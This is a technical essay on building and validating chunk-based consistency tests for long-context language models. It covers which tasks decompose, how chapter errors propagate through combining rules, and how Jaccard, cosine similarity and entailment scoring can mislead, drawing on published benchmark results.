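The chapter durations add up to 17 days, but the story lasts 42. The sum leaves out the 30 days between chapters 1 and 2, which belong to neither chapter. It also counts days 33–35 twice, because chapters 2 and 3 overlap, and days 1–2 twice, because the story flashes back to them. The sum is therefore 42 − 30 + 5 = 17.

A perfect reader would answer 42, which is 25 days from the reference. A careless reader who missed the month's gap would answer 12, which is only 5 days away, and would therefore score better.

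The errors can also cancel. If the gap had lasted five days instead of thirty, the story would have lasted 17 days and the sum would have been right. A tester who checked the rule against only that book would wrongly conclude that it worked.

Clearer instructions only partly help. *Speak, Memory* (2023) reproduces a prompt by Ted Underwood for estimating how much time passes in a short passage, with example rules for awkward cases. If a passage begins "the next morning", the previous day doesn't count, and neither do references to the past in dialogue. These rules make sense for a single passage, but if a tester adds up the estimates for successive passages, the total leaves out the night before any passage that begins this way. The prompt that Hamilton and colleagues use has no rules for these cases, so a model could include one gap and leave out the next.

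A better design would ask for the first and last date in each chapter, then take the earliest and latest dates across the book. This would handle both the gap and the parallel scenes. It would suit diaries, letters and news reports, but not most novels, because chapters in novels rarely give dates. Without dates, a model that sees only chapter 3 can't determine that its three days are the same three as in chapter 2. Choosing only novels told in chronological order would remove most flashbacks but leave the gaps and parallel scenes.

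### Splitting the loss into three terms

Many tasks decompose roughly but not perfectly, so it helps to separate the cost of splitting the text from other errors. Xu and colleagues do this with scores between 0 and 1. They divide the score of the combined answer by the score of the correct answer, and call the result ρ, or fidelity. They then write it as a product:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

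| Factor | What it compares | Why it falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The best answer that anyone could build from ideal chunk outputs, against the correct answer | The answer depends on links between chunks |
| Aggregator | The actual combining step against the best possible one, both using ideal chunk outputs | The combining step makes mistakes |
| Model | The actual chunk outputs against ideal ones, both using the actual combining step | The model makes mistakes on the chunks |

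Taking the negative logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum of losses, L:

L(system) = L(task) + L(aggregator) + L(model)

For example, if the three factors are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps about 68% of the possible score. The losses are 0.11, 0.05 and 0.22, and the largest comes from mistakes on the chunks. Together they add up to 0.38.

The equation holds by definition, because the intermediate scores cancel when the factors are multiplied. Its use is in separating the kinds of failure. In a consistency test, the tester can nearly eliminate the aggregator loss by combining the answers with code, and can deal with errors in the chunk answers at the next stage, when building the reference. The tester needs to deal with the task loss when choosing a task, because a better model can't reduce it while the chunk question and the rule stay the same.

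Xu and colleagues describe three regimes. In the "trivial" regime, all the losses are small. In the "silo effect", the task loss dominates, and splitting limits the score however good the model is. In "brain fog", the text is so long that a model performs poorly when it reads all of it, and splitting helps. They call this problem "model noise", but they also use that label for the model term in their formula, which covers mistakes on the chunks.

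They also prove that splitting the text must give better results beyond some length, provided that the loss from reading everything at once grows faster than the text while the loss per chunk stays bounded. Llama 3.1 70B gave some evidence that models behave this way. It looked up values in a list with perfect accuracy up to 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 0.91 at 64,000 and 0.15 at 128,000.

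### Which tasks gained from chunking

To test the framework, Xu and colleagues ran five models on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which they cut into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model processed the chunks and combined its own results. These experiments had gold labels, so the scores measure correctness rather than consistency.

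The table compares whole-text scores with the best chunked score for the two models that have both. Scores are accuracy, except for open questions and summaries, where they measure word overlap with the gold answer.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, chunked | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the Kth smallest or largest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
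| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summary | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Chunking helped on five of the six tasks, with very large gains on lists. On the number task, both of these models scored higher with chunks than the stronger GPT-4o did with the whole list (0.33). But picking the best of seven chunk sizes after seeing the results overstates the benefit of chunking. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, Llama 70B scored only 0.15 on the multiple-choice questions, below its whole-text score.

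A regime depends on both the task and the model, so a tester can't look it up for a task alone. Xu and colleagues class looking up values as trivial, but Llama 70B's score rose from 0.15 to 1.00 when they split the list, which fits their own description of brain fog. GPT-4o scored 1.00 on the full list, so splitting it could not improve the score.

Naming the masked character was the exception. The model reads a long script in which one character's name is missing and has to work out who it is from how the others talk and interact. Xu and colleagues say the clues are too spread out for any summary of a chunk to preserve them. Llama 70B's results fit this explanation, since its score rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest. But both models also scored below 0.2 with the whole script, so the task may have been too hard for them. Letting neighbouring chunks share 1,000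 tokens made no difference to Llama 70B's score on this task, which suggests that splitting clues at chunk boundaries didn't cause the low scores.

*ChunkRank* (2026) has a cleaner example of a task unsuited to splitting. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about short documents, either whole or in pieces, and the combining rule kept the first non-blank answer. On two sets of mostly single-fact questions, the two methods scored within two points of each other. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place, the model scored 55.1 with whole documents and 34.6 with pieces. These documents average about 1,300 tokens, far too short for length to affect the model's accuracy, so the gap comes from cutting them into 256-token pieces and from a rule that can't combine two facts.

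### How much text does a question need?

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far back a model has to look to predict the next token. They took passages from sources such as government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, and kept the cases where a model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the full passage. Then they hid all but the last 32 tokens and gradually revealed more until the model was right again. In 75–80% of cases, it needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

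This result doesn't mean that most questions about a book need only 96 tokens. Many tokens complete a word or a common phrase and are predictable from their own sentence. The study also left out every token that the models got wrong with the full passage, and these may include some of the hardest long-range cases. When the researchers required the model's whole range of likely next tokens to match, instead of just its top choice, the model often needed more text.

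*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the prequel benchmark mentioned earlier, works with questions instead of tokens. The model judges whether a character's invented backstory fits the novel. Annotators who knew the 13 books well labelled 795 backstories, and the researchers report that judging 88% of them requires evidence from several parts of the book.

That figure seems to count every backstory except the 94 that a single detail contradicts. It therefore includes all 434 consistent ones, where the reader can only check that nothing conflicts. Of the 361 contradictions, 267 were global, and that share, 74%, is probably the fairer figure.

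PRELUDE also shows how a reasonable combining rule can fail. Under the obvious rule, a backstory contradicts the book if it contradicts any chapter. This works for a claim that Eustace Scrubb was born in London, because the novel places his birth in Cambridge. But no chapter contradicts the claim that Faria, in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studied an Indian medical text and became an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected that claim because he never shows such expertise anywhere in the story. Even with a perfect reading of every chapter, the rule would probably label most of the 267 global contradictions, a third of the set, as consistent with the book.

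Other benchmarks need less of the book than they appear to. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on about 100 questions from each benchmark, giving it either the twenty most relevant passages or only the most relevant one. On InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions about novels, it scored 85.0 with twenty passages and 84.0 with one. On the true and false statements that Karpinska and colleagues collected, its score fell further, from 73.8 with twenty passages to 57.4 with one.

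*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing on a larger scale, with 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The evidence for a typical question took up 0.66% of the text, but only 11% of questions had all of it in one continuous block. Scores were about 1.1 points lower on a task's longer texts than on its shorter ones when the evidence was close together, and 2.0 points lower when it was far apart. These differences are small, and because the study compares existing questions, something else about the questions could explain them.

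### The method is most valid where the whole text matters least

A consistency test is valid only for decomposable tasks, which are the tasks that don't require considering distant parts of the text together. Hamilton and colleagues chose novels because of their "long-range semantic dependencies", but the method is sound only where those dependencies don't change the answer.

A task can require all of a text without requiring its parts to be read together. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, give the example of counting the syllables in a document. Every word adds to the total, but no word affects how many syllables another one has. The counts for separate chunks therefore add up to the count for the whole document, and a model that skips a page will get the total wrong.

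Tasks like this can still be hard for models. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gives models long lists of short texts to classify and count, for instance to find the most common category. The paper notes that a program could solve the task by having a model label each item and then tallying the labels. Even so, most of the models tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. A consistency test on such lists would be valid and would have inconsistencies to measure.

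The other half of their benchmark uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, which are harder to split. Players discuss the same spell for many turns, return to it much later, or decide afterwards that it never happened. Adding up the spells in each part of a transcript could count one spell three times and include another that the players cancelled.

Some tasks that seem to require combining distant parts of a text can still be split into chunks if the question asked of each chunk is changed. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduces a version of Oolong where the answer is a list of matching pairs. With 100 entries there are 4,950 possible pairs, but ten chunks of ten entries contain only 450 of them, so asking for the pairs in each chunk would miss 91%. Asking for each entry's label instead avoids this, because a program can form the pairs afterwards.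 GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it had to do the whole task at once, on inputs of only 32,000 tokens. No question about a chunk can recover a fact that the chunk doesn't contain, such as the name of Trollope's stranger.

Splitting a text may make some newer models less accurate. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of the work by Zhang and colleagues, in which a model writes code to split a text and calls itself on the parts. With this method, DeepSeek V3.2's score on Oolong rose from 0% to 42.1%, but Kimi K2's fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. The method is much more complex than making a fixed split and adding up the results, so a plain consistency test might not hurt Kimi K2 as much. Still, even if a task can in principle be split perfectly, the reference answer assembled from chunks can be worse than the full-text answer it is supposed to check.

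### Screening a candidate task

A tester can rule out most bad tasks in an afternoon:

1. Write down the question about the whole text, the question about one chunk, the maximum length of a chunk answer, and the combining rule as code. If the rule needs someone to interpret prose, choose another task.
2. Invent a story of five or six short chapters with a gap in time, two simultaneous scenes, a flashback and a character whose name comes out late. Answer every question by hand and apply the rule. If the result is wrong, change the chunk question or exclude texts with the feature that broke it.
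3. Take about ten real texts of a few thousand tokens, cut them up, and compare the model's chunked and whole-text answers. Length shouldn't matter much here, so if they disagree more than two runs on the same input do, suspect the cutting.
4. Remove one chunk answer at a time and see whether the combined answer changes. If only one chunk ever matters, the task is a search for a passage, and a retrieval test would measure that more directly.

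Final locations pass the second step only in chronological stories where characters keep the same names. Chapter summaries pass approximately, with some loss wherever a later chapter explains an earlier one. Elapsed time fails. Undated novels rarely allow a better question about each chapter, so a tester should probably drop the elapsed-time task for fiction.

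## Building the reference from short-context answers

Once a task has passed the screening, the tester collects the chunk answers. Their quality depends on how the tester cuts the text and questions the model, and a valid combining rule can't make up for poor answers.

### Cutting the text

Chapters are the obvious chunks for a novel. They usually end at a change of scene, so a cut there rarely splits an event in two. Hamilton and colleagues sampled only books with clearly marked chapters, so they didn't have to decide where to cut.

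The drawback is that chapters vary in length. Even if they average 3,696 tokens, some may be several times longer, and the model may answer questions about those less well. A tester can set a limit, say 6,000 tokens, and split any longer chapter at a scene break or, if there is none, between paragraphs. Transcripts and reports without chapters need to be split throughout.

Very small chunks cause a different problem, because they may leave out information the model needs. This is probably why, in experiments by Xu and colleagues, Llama 70B did worse on multiple-choice questions with 1,000-token chunks than with the whole text.

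Overlapping chunks help keep an event from being split at a boundary, but the combining rule must then handle duplicates. Taking a union of names works because repeated names are merged, whereas adding counts includes the overlapping text twice. If each 4,000-token chunk begins with the last 500 tokens of the previous one, a count of the word "harbour" will be about 14% too high. For tasks that require addition, the tester should either avoid overlap or label the repeated passage as background and tell the model to answer only about the text after it.

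### Asking about each chunk

Each chunk needs its own session. If the tester asked about all the chapters in one conversation, the model would have the earlier chapters and its own answers about them in its context window. By the end of a novel with 27 chapters of average length, the context would hold about 100,000 tokens, so the last answer would be a long-context answer.

Hamilton and colleagues allow one exception, a list of known characters that they pass from chapter to chapter. With this list, the tester can no longer run the chapters in parallel, and a wrong name from chapter 3 can reappear in every later prompt. Carrying forward only names seems sensible, because a running summary of the plot would make each answer depend on everything the model had written about the book so far, including its mistakes.

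The prompt for the whole novel has a slot for possible characters, with a note that it might be blank, but the May 2025 paper doesn't say whether the team filled it. Filling it would raise agreement by giving the model a checklist drawn from the reference, while leaving it blank would lower agreement because the model would have to choose its own form of each name. A tester can use either design but should report which one.

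The prompts should be worded the same in both conditions, apart from what has to change. The paper prints only the whole-novel prompts, so readers can't compare the two. Its sample answers for *Christmas at Thompson Hall* differ in length, although both have one sentence per chapter. GPT-4.1 wrote about 240 words when it summarised the five chapters separately and about 155 when it summarised the whole text.

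Much of the extra length is repetition. The whole-text answer describes Mrs. Brown's mistake with the mustard plaster once, but the chapter-by-chapter answers describe it in four of the five sentences. They repeat it because a summary of chapter 4 makes little sense to a reader who hasn't heard about the plaster. Telling the model to include only events from the chapter it is summarizing would probably remove some of the repetition.

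For models that reason before answering, the tester also has to set how much reasoning is allowed. If the limit is the same for every call, the model can do up to 27 times as much reasoning about the chapters as about the whole novel. This could matter a lot. On *LongBench Pro*, a set of 1,500 questions about long documents, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 56.07 without reasoning and 69.87 with it (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Giving the whole-novel call a much larger limit can at least reduce the imbalance.

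### Does length alone make answers worse?

The method assumes that a model answers questions about a chapter better than questions about a book. Hamilton and colleagues inferred this from how developers train models but did not test it. Du, Tian and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025).

One study took short problems that models can often solve, divided each into the facts and the question, and inserted padding between the two. Three of the four tasks came from standard tests of school arithmetic, multiple-choice knowledge and programming. In the fourth, the model had to add up three numbers from a list of fifty. The facts came at the start of the input and the question at the end, the two positions where models find information most easily.

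In a separate run, the model had to recite the facts and the question exactly, and any difference counted as a failure. With essays padding the input to about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as it did without padding. Its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%, so the model could find the information but used it less well.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers also tried blank spaces as padding, and then masked the padding so that the model couldn't attend to it. The only remaining difference was the distance between the facts and the question. The table shows percent accuracy for different amounts of masked padding.

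| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, none | Llama, 3,750 tokens | Llama, 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, none | Mistral, 3,750 tokens | Mistral, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 86.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 32.0 |
| School arithmetic | 86.1 | 84.4 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 51.5 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 51.8 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 | 26.9 |

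Every score fell, but these are small models. Larger ones held up much better when the researchers padded the problems with 30,000 blank spaces. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on programming, 1.0 on multiple choice and nothing on adding numbers. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on arithmetic. (The paper also has results for a Claude model, but it prints identical figures for two different tasks, so at least one row must be wrong.)

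Small models can lose accuracy even at the length of a chapter. With 3,750 tokens of padding, about the length of an average chapter in the forty novels, Llama had already lost 11 points on two of the four tasks. With essays as padding, Mistral's arithmetic score fell from 70.6 to 49.3 at 3,750 tokens and to 35.5 at 26,250, so about 60% of the drop occurred within the length of a chapter. For such models, a reference built from chapters already includes some of the errors that the test is supposed to detect.

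The best support for the method comes from a remedy that Du and colleagues tried, in which the model copied out the relevant facts from the long input, then solved the problem in a new session with only those facts. Mistral's arithmetic score at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5 to 66.7. GPT-4o's score on questions about document collections totalling 128,000 tokens rose only from 63.2 to 65.4.

All of this concerns inputs where the extra text is irrelevant. Removing padding takes away nothing needed to answer the question, but a chapter taken out of a novel may be missing context that the answer depends on.

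### Length profiles of newer models

The padded tests stop at about 30,000 tokens, which is shorter than most of the forty texts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens and gave each model one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average, and the drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

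The drop at a particular length can be steeper than those averages suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, and GLM-4.7 from 30.1 to 7.0. Part of each fall may be because the team removed the middle of any input that didn't fit in the model's window. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash declined gradually, by 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens.

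The losses also depended on the skill. When the researchers included lengths up to a million tokens, GPT-5.2's average for retrieval fell from 88.21 to 47.31, but the model still averaged 97.96 on learning to classify items from examples in the input. GLM-5 lost 80.6% of its score on question answering and nothing on classification. A tester therefore can't infer from a model's general decline with length how much better its short answers will be on a given task.

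Some models answer almost as well from a novel-length text as from a much shorter one. Chen and colleagues tested 46 models on documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and most did worse as the documents got longer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.50 on the shortest documents and 71.77 on the longest. It was one of five models that drafted the questions, which may have helped it, and each length used different documents. Even so, a drop of less than three points suggests that long texts don't have to produce much worse answers.

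The kind of question made more difference. Models scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower when they had to combine evidence from across the document than when the evidence was in one place. When a question requires combining evidence, the gap between chapter answers and whole-text answers could come from the difficulty of that step, which the tester's code does perfectly in the reference.

Newer frontier models do better on the longest inputs. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the GraphWalks network task fell 17.8 points, from 85.9 at 256,000 tokens to 68.1 at a million, according to Agentpedia. Claude Mythos 5's score fell 11.7 points over the same range, and it scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a related task in which the model lists the nodes that link to a given node. GPT-6 Astra's score on the eight-passage test suggests that retrieval, at least, now declines very little as inputs get longer.

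A tester can't rely on developers to publish the relevant curve for each new model. The contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists one test under long context, ProgramBench. A tester asking about characters in novels will probably have to measure the effect of length directly.

### If long-context answers catch up

The method treats a disagreement as evidence against the long-context answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each type of answer is wrong. The table covers only the cases where exactly one of the two answers is wrong, assuming that their errors are independent.

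| Reference wrong | Long-context answer wrong | Chance that the long-context answer is the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 89% |
| 5% | 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 32% |

With the error rates in the first row, a tester can reasonably treat a low agreement score as a sign of poor long-context reading. When both answers are equally reliable, neither is more likely to be the wrong one in a disagreement. In the last row, most disagreements are errors in the reference, so reading the whole book better could lower a model's agreement score.

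Disagreements would still be useful after the gap closed, because a human reader could use them to find the few passages to check. But the score would no longer measure long-context ability, and the tester couldn't tell this from the score. The agreement score would be about 86% in both the second and fourth rows, because exactly one answer is wrong 14% of the time in each.

A tester can check this without paying readers by including questions that a program can answer, such as how many times a character's name appears. The tester can then see whether the model's chapter counts add up to a more accurate total than its count for the whole book. This gives only a rough indication, since length affects some skills much more than others. A few human checks on the real task would be better evidence.

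### What a chapter leaves out

Short-context answers can also be worse when a chapter doesn't contain the needed information, however well the model reads it. When GPT-4.1 summarized the chapters of *Christmas at Thompson Hall* separately, it didn't name the stranger, Mr. Jones, until chapter 5. Its whole-text answer named him in the sentence about chapter 2.

The better-informed answer therefore counts as a mismatch with the reference. A model that could no longer retrieve the man's name by the end of the story would match the reference more closely on this point.

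The effect doesn't always occur. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same story with each chapter in its own message, and again with the chapters shuffled, it called the man a stranger in its sentence about chapter 2 both times and used his name only from chapter 4 onwards. The model had the later chapters in all three cases, so whether it uses information from them seems to vary with the format, or perhaps just from run to run.

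Telling the model to describe each chapter using only what the reader knows at that point would bring the two answers closer together, but it would also change the task. The model would have to leave out information from later chapters, and failing to do so would count against it in the same way as failing to read.

For a location or a duration, missing information can make the chapter answer wrong rather than just less specific. The chapter might say only that a character "went back to the house", when the house was named forty pages earlier. A model given only this chapter could answer "the house", leave the location blank, or guess.

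Research on automated fact-checking shows how often dividing a document into chunks changes a model's answer. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), Godbole and Jia studied models that decide whether a document supports a claim. Some of these models can't accept a long document, so developers divide it and count the claim as supported if any chunk supports it. To isolate the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia took a 7-billion-parameter checker that can read long documents and ran it on both full documents and 500-token chunks.

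Splitting the documents into chunks made the checker stricter, and it labeled claims as supported 6% less often on average. It rejected more of the claims that human annotators had marked as supported, but also more of the unsupported ones.

Claims that draw on several parts of a document were the most likely to go from supported to unsupported when the document was split into chunks. Godbole and Jia looked at pairs of neighbouring words in each claim and checked whether any single chunk contained as many of them as the full document did. When no chunk did, splitting the document changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims in 8 of 11 datasets. When a chunk did, the rate was below 10% in 9 of the 11. Changes from unsupported to supported stayed below 5%.

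This is very close to a consistency test, since the same model judges the same claim with the whole text and with pieces of it. When the evidence for a claim is scattered, the two verdicts probably differ because the chunks left the checker without enough evidence to accept a true claim. A tester who used the chunks as the reference would instead conclude that the checker becomes too lenient when it reads long documents.

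### How chapter errors reach the combined answer

Even when each chapter contains everything the model needs, some chapter answers will be wrong. The combining rule determines how those errors affect the combined answer. The examples in the table are for a novel with 27 chapters, the benchmark average, and assume equally long chapters and independent errors unless stated otherwise.

| Rule | Error in each chapter | Effect on the reference |
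|---|---|---|
| Joining | 10% chance that the sentence is wrong | About 10% of the summary is wrong |
| Adding | Typically 50% too high or too low | Total is typically off by about 10% |
| Adding | 20% too high in every chapter | Total is 20% too high |
| Union | 10% chance of an invented character | 2.7 invented characters on average |
| Latest value | 10% chance of a wrong location | 10% chance of a wrong final location |
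| Maximum | 2% chance of a figure above the true maximum | 42% chance of a wrong answer |

Random errors partly cancel when the chapter estimates are added. If each of 27 chapters covers one day and the typical error per chapter (the standard deviation) is half a day, the typical error in the total is 0.5 × √27, or 2.6 days. This is 9.6% of the total, compared with 50% for each chapter. A bias that all the chapters share doesn't cancel. If the model overestimates every chapter by 20%, the total will be 20% too high however many chapters there are. In this example, it would be 32.4 days instead of 27.

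The errors of a single model probably fall between these extremes, since it has similar biases in every chapter. A correlation of 0.2 between the errors in any two chapters raises the typical error in the total from 9.6% to 24%. Errors also cancel less when some chapters cover much more time than others. If 26 chapters cover a day each and one covers 100 days, a typical error of 50% in each chapter leaves the total off by about 40%, because nearly all of the error comes from the 100-day chapter.

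Taking the union of the chapter lists can correct omissions, but it keeps every invented character. If the model has a 20% chance of overlooking a character in each chapter, it will almost never miss someone who appears in five chapters, since it would have to overlook them all five times. But if it has a 10% chance of inventing a character in each chapter, the final list has a 94% chance of containing at least one invention. Taking the maximum has the same weakness, because a single misread sum of money can replace the right answer from every other chapter.

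With the latest-value rule, each character's final location depends only on the last chapter in which the model reports them. Later reports replace earlier errors, so a longer book doesn't necessarily make the reference worse. But the model may report a character in a chapter where they don't appear. Suppose Agnes leaves the story in chapter 10 and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting her in each of the 17 later chapters. The chance of at least one false report is then 29%, and any false report would replace her true location. Carrying forward a list of names may raise this risk, since each prompt would include the names of characters who have left.

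Running the model on every chapter three times can reduce the random errors. If the runs were independent, a majority vote would cut a 10% chance of a wrong location to about 3%. Keeping only names that appear in at least two runs would remove most names that the model invented in only one run. For durations, averaging the three estimates would reduce the typical error in the total from 9.6% to 5.6%. This triples the number of chapter calls and won't remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

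A second reference is also worth building for a few books, using different cuts, for example by splitting each chapter in half. Both references come from the same model reading the same text in short chunks. If they disagree with each other nearly as much as with the long-context answer, the tester can't attribute the long-context disagreement to the length of the book.

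## Scoring how well the two answers agree

Once the tester has a chunk-based reference, they score how well the long-context answer agrees with it. The choice of measure matters a lot because the same pair of answers can score 0.5 on one and 0 on another.

### Categories, sets and numbers

When the model picks its answer from a fixed list, such as "alive", "dead" or "unclear", the tester can use exact match, which scores 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. If the model chooses its own words, synonyms count as disagreement, so "the harbour" and "the docks" score 0, the same as "the harbour" and "the farm". A list of allowed answers fixes this, provided that the model gets the same list with each chapter and with the whole book.

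For sets, the usual measure is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items the two sets share divided by the number of different items in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the six-chapter story, each answer is a set of three name-and-place pairs. The reference has Ruth at the harbour, Victor aboard a ship and Agnes at the farm, while the long-context answer has Victor at the harbour. Two of the four distinct pairs appear in both sets, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.50. This is lower than the 0.67 from counting by character because Victor's wrong place leaves an unmatched pair in each set. If the model had left Victor out altogether, the overlap would have been higher, at 2/3.

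Jaccard overlap also falls when one list is longer than the other. A reference built from 27 chapters might name 40 characters, including minor ones. Because the prompt for the whole novel specifies a brief response, the model might list only the 15 main characters. Even if all 15 locations match, the overlap is 15/40, or 0.38. This could partly explain why the benchmark's location scores are low even for short books. To check, a tester can report the share of long-context entries that match the reference (15 of 15) and the share of reference entries that the long-context answer includes (15 of 40).

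Hamilton and colleagues combine Jaccard overlap with similarity of meaning but don't explain how. Their chance baseline is near zero, which suggests that a place counts toward the score only when the character's name matches. A plain average of the two measures would probably give unrelated lists a score well above zero.

Scoring numerical answers requires a measure of relative error, the difference between the two answers divided by one of them. Suppose the reference is 20 days and the long-context answer is 10. The difference is 50% of the reference but 100% of the long-context answer, so the agreement score (one minus the error) is either 0.5 or 0. Hamilton and colleagues don't say which answer is their denominator.

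Dividing the difference by the reference favours low guesses. An answer of half the reference scores 0.5, but an answer of twice the reference scores 0. Dividing by the larger of the two numbers instead gives both answers 0.5 and keeps every score between 0 and 1. The same difference still lowers the score more for small counts than for large ones: 1 and 2 score 0.5, while 101 and 102 score 0.99.

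### Facts that embedding similarity misses

Two summaries of the same book rarely share much wording, so testers often compare them with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

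The cosine between the two answers' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. But texts with similar wording get similar vectors, even when one has a fact wrong.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested whether a small embedding model would place a faithful rewrite of a text closer to the original than a near-copy with one false fact. A language model wrote both versions for each of 8,327 short texts. In one near-copy, a magnesium surface became a beryllium one. The embedding model placed the false version closer in 99.58% of cases, with an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.99, against 0.83 for the faithful rewrite. The length of the rewrites made the test harder, since they were about five times as long as the originals and the gap in similarity widened as they got longer. But even the quarter of rewrites that had grown least scored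 0.12 lower than the false versions on average. Training the model on this task raised its share of correct rankings from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

Embedding models handle negation badly too. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.98 between a long sentence about research grants and the same sentence with "not" added. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three embedding models scored the similarity of "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" at 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96.

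A wrong outcome lowers the score even less in a long summary. Many embedding models produce a text's vector by averaging over its parts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a summary's vector is the average of its sentence vectors and that the sentences are unrelated. Replacing one of five sentences with an unrelated one then lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.80, but replacing one of 27 lowers it only to 0.96. With one sentence per chapter, a model could therefore get the ending of a 27-chapter novel completely wrong and lose only 0.04. Comparing the summaries chapter by chapter makes such errors easier to find, especially if the tester looks at the lowest scores as well as the average.

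### How length affects embedding similarity

Unrelated texts can also look more alike as they get longer. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between different comments at each length. With the embedding model DeBERTa, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, and with BGE it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

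The effect is large enough to create false findings. An earlier study by Liu concluded that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after late 2022. To check this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The random comments reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservative and liberal users.

The same problem could affect the novel benchmark, because its summaries have one sentence per chapter, so novels with more chapters get longer summaries. The May 2025 paper doesn't name its embedding model. If that model behaves like BGE, unrelated summaries of long novels will get higher similarity scores than unrelated summaries of short ones, which could explain part of GPT-4.1's steady score of 0.80 to 0.82.

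Researchers disagree about the cause. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that variety within a text matters more than its length. They prove that if the k sentences of a text have an average cosine distance of C from each other (one minus the cosine), the averaged vector lies at an average distance of

1 − √(1 − (k − 1)C/k)

from the sentences. For ten sentences, that comes to 0.09 when C is 0.2 and 0.26 when C is 0.5. So the vector of a varied text represents each of its sentences less well, and averaging also pulls the vectors of different texts together. For novels the two explanations are hard to separate, since a longer summary usually covers more varied events.

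There is also some evidence against a length effect. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong effect of length alone on the cosine across 4,410 examples. But it compared paragraphs with their own paraphrases, whereas Liu and Shu compared unrelated comments. Length may raise the cosine for unrelated texts but barely change it for matching ones.

A difference in length can also lower the similarity score between two answers. In Adeola's experiment, the more a faithful rewrite lengthened the original, the less similar the two were. GPT-4.1's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Christmas at Thompson Hall* was longer than its whole-text summary, which may have lowered their similarity score even where they agreed. Setting the same word limit per chapter in both conditions would help.

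### Entailment and model judges

An entailment model decides whether one text follows from another. It can catch a changed name or an added "not" that barely changes the cosine similarity. Entailment in one direction doesn't guarantee it in the other. In Adeola's example, "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching ...", but the second doesn't entail the first. A tester therefore has to check both directions. The long-context answer leaves nothing out if it entails every claim in the reference, and it adds nothing if the reference entails every claim it makes.

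For Trollope's second chapter, the score depends on which answer is checked against the other, because only GPT-4.1's whole-text answer named the stranger. The whole-text answer supports the claim that Mrs. Brown put the plaster on a stranger, but the chapter answer doesn't support the claim that she put it on Mr. Jones. Checking only whether the chapter answer's claims follow from the whole-text answer would avoid penalising the model for knowing his name, but it would also miss anything the model had invented. A claim may fail to follow because the other answer contradicts it or just doesn't mention it, so the tester should count contradictions separately.

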